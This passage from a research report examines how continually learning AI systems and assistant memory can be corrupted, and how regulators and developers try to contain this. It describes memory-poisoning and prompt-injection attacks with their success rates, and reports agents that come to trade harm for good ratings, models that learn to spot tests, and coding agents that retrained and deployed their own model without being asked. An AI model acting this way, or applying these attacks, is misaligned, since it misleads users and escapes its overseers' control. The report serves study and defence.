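The first night gives better evidence that bad lessons cause the decline, because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 fell that low. Learning from failed attempts therefore probably caused the decline, at least when lessons are few.

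### How far the results reach

The study has one author, whose company funded it and owns the intellectual property, but the data and code are public, so others can check the results. The most important limit is that WebShop tests a simple skill. In the 12 runs that collapsed there, the model bought something on only 4% of exam tasks, so "collapse" mostly means that it stopped completing purchases. One lesson can probably undo a habit that one lesson can teach, but a subtler skill, such as choosing the best product, might take more bad lessons to destroy.

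All the users were simulated too, and simulated users are usually more polite than real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of real people's. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-4o, 49% compared with 15.3%. Real users might therefore respond politely to fewer failures, leaving a reader fewer to misread.

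Real users might also give the model less to learn from. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers tended to say they were busy and then stop replying, while simulated ones kept asking about the price. Silence cannot mislead Reader 3, but it teaches the model nothing, and Reader 3's runs already had too few lessons.

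### Systems where updates helped

Other systems have improved by learning in use, mostly over much shorter periods. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026) describes a service that updates a model's adapter while the model works. It was tested on Qwen3-8B, which has about 13 times as many weights as Kongsilp's main model. Another model tried to talk Qwen3-8B into breaking its rules, and adapted its attacks as the defence improved. The defence succeeded 27.2% of the time before training and 75.2% afterwards. Giving the model earlier examples to read instead, without changing any weights, resulted in a success rate of 24.1%.

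An automatic checker scored every conversation, an advantage that Kongsilp's readers lacked. The test had only 100 scenarios, and the final score covered scenarios the model had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet seen, the model averaged 61.2%, still a large improvement. Reusing old conversations helped up to a point, but with one training method, keeping them for too many updates made performance collapse. This somewhat supports the idea that repetition harmed the runs with Reader 3, though the two systems train differently.

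An accurate checker does not always prevent a collapse either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming problems and checked their answers with a program. In one run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by the 200th. Over ten shorter rounds of training, the larger model ended at 11.8% on average. Stopping each round near its expected peak raised this to 22.2%, and a different update rule raised it to 20.7%. Kongsilp's true-outcome runs may have stayed stable for so long because they only imitated successful attempts, whereas Lin used reinforcement learning.

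Larger models can also learn from users without a checker. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 14,000 real conversations. Their method does not sort answers into good and bad. It shows the model the user's next message and measures how that changes the probability of each token in the earlier answer:

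adjustment = log(probability after seeing the message ÷ probability before)

If a user asks for a plain yes or no and then complains about a longer answer, the extra words become less likely and the training discourages them. Most test scores rose, and few fell. Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general test of answer quality but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and programming requests. The conversations came from a fixed collection, so the experiment could not show whether errors would build up over many nights.

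Learning from live reactions seems easiest when users care about something they can see. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who wanted things like less formatting, more detailed grading or friendlier comments. A model with 4 billion weights learned their preferences in about 10 sessions on average, and one with 32 billion took about 12. Neither test lasted long enough to show a decline like the one in Kongsilp's runs.

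Users' reactions can also reveal faults that an AI judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) disputes the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that such feedback is hard to learn from. Models revising answers from real conversations fixed the problem 16–27% more often when they saw the user's complaint. AI judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred general changes in style. A larger model judging its own work might therefore miss what its user has noticed, and no one has yet run Kongsilp's year-long test on such a model.

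## Assistants that store false memories

A model whose weights no longer change can still pick up bad lessons if it saves notes in one conversation and reads them in another. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all have this kind of memory, and some companies have already tried to plant advertising in it.

### How an assistant saves and uses a note

Most notes are short statements about the user, such as a preferred writing style, a current project or a standing request to cite sources. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing them. In some products, including ChatGPT, the model saves notes during a conversation by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program goes through the conversation afterwards and picks out what to keep. Users can ask for a note, but both methods can also save one without a request. If someone asks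 the assistant to summarise a web page, the page becomes part of the conversation, so a stranger's words can cause a note to be saved.

In a later conversation, the software gives the model saved notes along with the user's new message. It may include all the notes, search for those that resemble the message, or have another model choose the relevant ones. The model no longer sees the web page, so it cannot tell a planted note about the user's favourite airline from one the user asked for unless the software recorded where each note came from. It follows the planted note because memory is meant to help it follow the user's preferences.

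Prompt injection is text that an assistant should only read but treats as an instruction. Its effect normally ends with the conversation. But an assistant with memory may act on a planted instruction weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in, as the threat analyst David Kasabji explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026).

### Companies that planted recommendations

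In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this method to promote themselves, and called it AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one company sold security products. The most aggressive requests were to save whole passages of marketing copy. The researchers traced the trend to free software that adds such buttons to a website, so a company needs little technical skill to try it.

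Microsoft found evidence of attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. It showed a saved note only in a demonstration with a fictional website. Its examples of harm are also invented, including a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

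The count is probably too low for the web as a whole, since it covers only links that appeared in emails. Microsoft noted that every case involved a real business and none involved criminals, but this is partly because the search targeted promotional messages.

Microsoft says that Copilot blocks known patterns of prompt injection, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users see and delete their saved notes. It advises people to check where such buttons lead and to look through their notes occasionally. It also published searches that companies' security staff can use to find assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A marketer could avoid these searches by choosing other words.

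Separating outside content from the user's messages may not help much against these buttons either, because the request arrives in the box where the user normally types and looks like the user's own message. An assistant could refuse to save anything from a pre-filled request until the user confirms it.

### How often planted notes work

In experiments, how often these attacks succeed depends heavily on what else is in the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory many people share. The agent saves a record of how it handled each request and consults similar records when a new request comes in. The attacker asks misleading questions to make the agent save faulty reasoning. In one test, the attacker tried to make a medical agent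 answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for shopping, medical records and exam questions, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack messages planted a record in the agent's memory, and the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 76.8% of later questions about the chosen patient, medicine, product or term. The shopping and medical agents did almost as well as before on other questions.

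In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack with smaller models and found that a few legitimate records could almost stop it. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

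Two of those six records were about the patient under attack, which may explain why so few were enough. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the other users' requests never mentioned the attacker's subject. Raising the number of these requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical database, but the rate stayed above 80% on another and in the shop. Honest data protects best when it covers the same subject as the attack, as with false votes on a chatbot's answers.

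The attack's success also depends on how many records the agent consults. Sunil and colleagues' agent normally looked at the three most similar records, which were mostly honest. When it looked at ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 27% against Llama. The memory held six honest records and four attack messages, so the agent was probably looking at all of them. The study used only one pair of patients, so the rates could be quite different for others.

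Most personal assistants keep each user's notes separate, so an attacker has to plant a false note through something the user opens. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on six leading models of spring 2026, using documents that contained hidden requests to save a false note. When the note was meant to change how the assistant carried out tasks, the models saved it in anywhere from 6.5% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4). If the user later asked for something related, the software retrieved the note at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60–89% of cases. Across all stages, the attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time for unrelated ones.

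The researchers had used another model to refine the wording of the attack over many attempts. A simpler attack from earlier work made the two GPT models save a note less than 5% of the time. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had picked these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but doesn't show how common it is.

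A longer conversation history seems to make planted notes less effective. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna about 50 ordinary conversations to remember, then planted one instruction and let it carry on working. Across the five memory systems they tested, the instruction affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, and the rate in every system was lower than without the earlier conversations. But even a low rate can add up over many tasks. In the system with the 5.3% rate, the instruction took effect at least once in 45% of the runs.

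### Bad lessons from an agent's own experience

Memory can make an agent less safe even when nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of attempts that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

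The problems were ordinary programming work, so the notes probably contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience without considering whether it applies. Notes full of advice on completing tasks may also make refusal seem out of place. Giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject would help show whether the decline was caused by the content of the original notes or merely by their presence.

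The same study found that agents can learn to please people at someone else's expense. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds of conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its behaviour on test requests suddenly became much worse. Training on approval also contributed to ChatGPT's flattery, but here a single well-rated mistake in the agent's notes was apparently enough to cause the change, without any update to the model's weights.

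To test this more systematically, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then a request where it would do harm. In one, a medical agent praised for reassuring people suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories for the test, the figure does not show how often real agents would collect such misleading histories.

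Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Across the shortcut cases, the average rate of harmful behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Notes can also do harm by going out of date. A delivery address may be correct when the assistant saves it and wrong a year later. Hu (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave models outdated notes along with a tool that always had the right value. Larger models were better at ignoring an outdated note presented plainly, but were especially likely to trust one that looked recent. Adding metadata (information about the notes) helped all four models tested but fully solved the problem only for the larger ones. Resolving the conflict between note and tool before the model saw the notes worked for all four.

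### Notes compared with weights

A planted note is easier to remove than a bad lesson in the weights, and deleting it leaves everything else the assistant has learned intact. One proposal for safer learning systems is therefore to keep all new learning in readable text.

An assistant's notes are hard to check in practice. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that users and developers still lack tools for tracing which notes an assistant retrieved and how they influenced its answer. Someone who gets a strange recommendation may have to read hundreds of notes to find the cause, and the one responsible may look harmless.

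Notes also take effect without the kind of check that even Cursor's frequent updates had to pass before release. A saved note can change an assistant's behaviour in the next conversation, and every user has different notes. A company can test the frozen model thoroughly and still not know how it will behave with a particular person's notes.

Deleting the original note may not be enough, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, which then serves as another example to follow. Yang and colleagues saw this in all five memory systems. In one of them, 63% of the retrievals that returned planted material included something saved after the original note. Agents can also pass notes to one another. In *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, planted notes did more harm when they came from other agents or tools than when they came through a user's messages.

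### Ways to protect an assistant's memory

Asking users to confirm every note could let them stop a planted one, but frequent requests would annoy people, who might start approving them without reading. The security company Forcepoint suggests asking only when a note looks risky, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Its system would raise a note's risk score for phrases such as "from now on" or for a supplier the assistant has not seen before, and would give extra weight to anything about payments or security contacts. If a new note contradicted an old one, the system would hold it back until the user confirmed it. This works well if the old note is true, but if the planted note came first, the system would hold back the correction.

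Forcepoint also suggests recording where each note came from. This makes a bad recommendation easier to investigate, but it is difficult to use the source to decide which notes to trust. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a system that ranked notes from untrusted sources lower when the assistant searched its memory. The results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. In another test, the ranking pushed out every note the assistant needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Much of what people want an assistant to remember comes from emails and web pages, so a strict rule against outside sources also removes useful notes.

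A similar approach is to mark outside text as untrusted while the assistant is reading it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often six models saved a false note about the user's preferences or beliefs with this defence, with a plain instruction not to save notes from outside content, and with both:

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Marking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 69.6% | 16.0% |
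| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

The same defence could work almost perfectly on one model and poorly on another, so developers need to test it on their own models. Carefully refined instructions cut Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%.

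Another option is to separate facts from instructions. An assistant could freely save that its user is vegetarian, but save a rule about which restaurant to recommend only if the user had typed it. But a false fact can have the same effect as an instruction. In Forcepoint's own example, a hidden sentence on a web page presents a company as the official provider for emergency travel bookings. It reads like a fact, and an assistant that believes it will send its user to that company. In *Utility Under Attack*, a filter that screened the content of new notes rejected none of 360 false statements.

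Filters have done better in other tests. *HEAMS* (2026) had a language model check notes for signs of poisoning both before saving them and before using them. Together, the two checks reduced the share of the assistant's answers influenced by planted notes from 60% to 11.39%. The two results may differ because the attacks did. A note that contains instructions has suspicious wording, but recognising a plain false statement requires knowing the truth.

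A model's confidence is a poor guide to which records to trust. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each new record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records it considered, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were planted.

Giving notes an expiry date would limit how long a bad one can do harm, and would also remove outdated addresses and preferences. Dong and colleagues point out that it would not stop an attacker who plants a note shortly before it is needed. Copies could also outlast the original note, because a record that an agent saved yesterday while following a year-old planted note would have yesterday's date. To prevent this, the software would have to pass on the original note's date and source to anything the agent writes under that note's influence.

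For important decisions, the assistant can check a note against a source that users cannot change. Sunil and colleagues suggest that medical agents could check the hospital's database to see whether one patient's records had really moved to another's. A bank or an employer could check payment details the same way. No such database lists the best supplier or the websites to trust, and the companies in Microsoft's report were trying to influence those judgements.

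## Freezing, limiting and testing updates: rules for systems that keep learning

The simplest way to keep users from teaching an AI system bad lessons is to prevent it from learning while it serves them. Most developers of large language models already freeze a model's weights before testing it, so people use the same model that passed the tests.

Freezing also gives staff time to examine feedback as a whole before training a model on it. But the next version can still learn the wrong thing from that feedback. In April 2025, ChatGPT's weights did not change during conversations, but OpenAI trained a new version partly on users' ratings and released it without testing it for flattery. Freezing also doesn't stop planted notes or a "repeat after me" command, which work without changing the weights.

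Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If someone finds a wording that gets around the model's refusals, it will keep working until the developer releases a new version or adds a filter outside the model. Similarly, if a spam filter were frozen for a year, spammers who found a way past it could keep using that method.

### Test results that expire

Government safety institutes typically receive a model from its developer, test it and write a report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this works only if users get the model that the institute tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the report describes an earlier version and becomes less reliable with every update.

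The Initiative's imaginary coding assistant, for example, refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals and say, many of them truthfully, that they are security professionals. If updates reward whatever satisfies users, the assistant can gradually learn to give in when someone objects.

Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason and five are criminals. All 100 are pleased when the assistant gives in. The criminals' victims never rate the conversation, so the feedback always favours giving in, even though nobody has attacked the learning process.

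In the Initiative's other scenarios, the assistant picks up hacking techniques from honest security researchers, or learns to recognise the formal style of a test and behaves more cautiously during tests. All of these are thought experiments, but the work of Williams and colleagues gives them some support. Their small model learned to manipulate gullible users while scoring about the same as before on public tests.

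A model that learns from every conversation also learns from its tests, so frequent retesting may only make it better at passing them. The developer could leave test conversations out of the training data, but outside inspectors would then have to reveal which conversations were tests, and the developer could give those special treatment.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The public examples since then are narrower. Cursor retrained Composer on programmers' reactions, and a research system called *SIA-W* updates an agent's weights from feedback on its tasks. On a test of classifying legal charges, this raised the agent's score 16 percentage points more than improving only the software around the model did. Neither system is a general chatbot that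 learns continuously from the public, so test results that go out of date as a model learns are still mainly a future problem for the most widely used models.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Two of its articles deal directly with systems that learn after release.

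The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. In these loops, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) relates this to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which the data a model receives in use no longer resembles its training data. In a feedback loop, the model's own outputs cause that change.

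Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", and requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people. The second requirement seems to include honest mistakes. Neither requirement specifies a method or an acceptable error rate, so a troll filter, a limit on each user's influence and a release gate could all count towards meeting them.

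The general rule on attackers refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Someone with a valid account who gives false ratings is arguably not unauthorised, but the specific mention of data poisoning suggests that lawmakers meant to cover such attacks.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" after release normally requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The explanatory note on the Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

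For most uses that the law lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, providers carry out the assessment themselves. A company can therefore write and approve its own plan for future changes, and it has a reason to define the permitted changes broadly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls this a strategic choice. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the series that includes this paper had support or input from Apple and Microsoft. One of the paper's borderline cases is a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring software on the past year's applications. The retraining may shift the results for different demographic groups, even though it looks like routine maintenance.

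These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The exemption for planned changes will matter little before those dates, because the requirements are what the assessments check.

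The new regulation also allows the Commission to limit Article 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not cover whether a system's design changes when it alters its own weights by learning.

Most of the systems that have learned from hostile or misleading users are not high-risk in ordinary use. A general chatbot has no conformity assessment describing its intended purpose. CERRE points out that regulators therefore have no baseline for judging later changes.

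### A medical device with a plan for its updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan sets out the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

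CERRE describes a hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of death or a major complication within 30 days of an operation. As an example with invented figures, a plan for this program might commit the manufacturer to retraining it once a year on recent patients, without changing its inputs or what it predicts. The manufacturer would keep 20,000 operations out of the training data for testing. The retrained version would replace the old one only if, in every age group, the number of complications it predicted was within 10% of the number that occurred.

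| Age | Operations | Complications | Predicted by old version | Predicted by update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 12,000 | 480 | 490 | 500 |
| 65 to 79 | 6,000 | 480 | 470 | 475 |
| 80 and over | 2,000 | 240 | 310 | 250 |

The old version's prediction for the oldest patients was 29% too high, and the update reduces this to 4%. The update passes in every group, so the manufacturer can release it. If the update had predicted 560 complications among the youngest patients, it would have failed, however much it improved for the oldest.

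Even if the update passes these tests, it may still be unsafe elsewhere in the hospital. In CERRE's example, another company's program monitors patients after surgery and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high risk score. The update lowers the average score of the oldest patients from 15.5% to 12.5%. If the monitoring program treats scores above 15% as high, many of these patients will get looser alarm limits, although they are just as ill as before. The update therefore makes the risk scores more accurate but may make the monitoring program worse, even though nobody has changed that program. CERRE thinks the update would probably not count as a substantial modification if regulators judged it on its own.

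Yearly retraining can also create a feedback loop of the kind that Article 15 addresses. Suppose one group of patients has complications in 20% of operations with ordinary care, but in 10% with extra care. The program gives these patients a high score, so doctors give them extra care. The complication rate in the next year's data is therefore 10%, so the update lowers their score. Doctors then stop the extra care, and the rate returns to 20%.

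The update passes its test because 10% was the actual rate among the patients in the data. To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to record which patients received extra care and estimate what their risk would have been without it. The plan should include this from the start, since hospitals may not be able to reconstruct the records later.

### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a learning system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. Comparing against that fixed version is important because, as with Cursor's release tests, a developer who compared each version only with the previous one could miss a series of small losses.

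An update that changes a system's behaviour little on average can still change it seriously in rare cases. If a backdoor responds to one request in a million, a test with 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. Measuring how far the weights have moved does not solve this, because a small movement can change an important behaviour and a large one can leave it intact. Strict limits would also block useful learning, and Hu and Duan found a similar dilemma with steady poisoning.

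Researchers could also monitor the mechanism behind a behaviour. If they knew which internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after each update that those features still worked. In the Initiative's example, inspectors watch 50 such features. This would take much less work than trying every possible request, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers do not yet have mature ways to follow its features through training.

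### Logs, separate parts and readable updates

A developer could log in detail what a model trains on and when. The log would help investigators if something went wrong, but it would not record what the model learned from the data. For example, the polite thanks that ruined some of Kongsilp's models would look harmless in a log.

Repairs could also take a lot of computation. If a developer discovers that a system learned a bad lesson 90 days ago, the developer can restore the version from before the lesson and retrain it on everything since then except the bad data, which means repeating 90 days of updates. Training separate models on slices of the data would reduce the work, because only one of them would have learned the lesson and need retraining.

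Logs might also help settle who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination and a software company that adapts the developer's model for insurers. An insurance agent's use then gradually makes the model discriminate. A log could show that the agent's data caused the change, but the agent may have had no way to recognise the danger. If every customer's model learns separately, inspectors would need to monitor each one, which Wilf-Townsend warns could threaten privacy.

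The Initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a fixed part of the system, separate from the part that learns. But both parts influence the same answers, so the learning part can override the fixed one. Kongsilp's models learned only through a small adapter, yet some stopped completing purchases after one night.

A separate frozen model that checks every answer would be harder to override. But training the learning model on the checker's decisions may teach it to get past the checker, as happened with the booking assistant in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

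Storing updates as readable notes avoids some of these problems, since deleting all the notes restores the tested model. But people can read a note and still not foresee its effect. For example, notes from ordinary programming work made Shao and colleagues' coding agent refuse fewer harmful requests. Notes can also tell an agent about a customer's preferences, but they may be a poor substitute for practice when the agent needs a difficult new skill.

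### Poison that arrives in small pieces

A developer who trains in large batches can examine all the new data together before using it. A system that learns from each message as it arrives has to check each one mostly in isolation. An attacker can exploit this by spreading what they want the system to learn over many messages that each look harmless.

Suppose a filter gives every message a suspicion score, and each poisoned message scores a tenth of a standard deviation above normal. Nobody could pick out one such message. But the average of 1,000 of them would be more than three standard errors above normal, which a check on the whole group should notice. If the attacker mixes the same 1,000 into a million ordinary messages, the overall average rises by only a tenth of a standard error, and the check will miss them.

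A check on groups of messages has to put the attacker's messages in the same group. Grouping by account fails if the attacker has many accounts. Grouping by subject is more promising because, for example, false claims about a company usually have to mention the company. But a developer cannot watch every subject closely, and messages that reward the system for a general habit, such as writing insecure code, may have no subject in common.

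### Agents that retrained their own model

All these safeguards depend on the developer knowing when an update takes place. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes coding agents that, during routine maintenance, retrained the model they ran on without being told to.

The same open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into kelp, an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to make the system work, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model.

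The agent decided that the model was causing the problem, so it fine-tuned the model and replaced the original with the new version. The new version then powered the application and all later copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the problem had a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they did not always complete the update.

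Irregular also showed that such retraining could have lasting side effects. An updated model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model, and testing only kelp queries would not have revealed either one.

The experiments show that an ordinary repair request can lead an agent to retrain a model, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies. The set-up made retraining attractive, because the model had no knowledge of kelp and the agent had everything it needed to train it on the subject. The agents also had a sensible reason to retrain, since fine-tuning is a normal way to improve a model.

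Such a repair to a high-risk system could also have legal consequences. According to CERRE, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can become its provider under the AI Act and take on the provider's duties. An agent could put the company using it in this position before anyone there knew the model had changed.

Irregular argues that organisations should decide separately whether an agent may modify a model and how to evaluate and approve the result. Permission to train models and permission to release software may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can change what all later users receive. A company could let the agent prepare a new model and explain why it is needed, but give it no way to deploy the model. Someone else could then test the model for other problems as well as the fault the agent was trying to fix.
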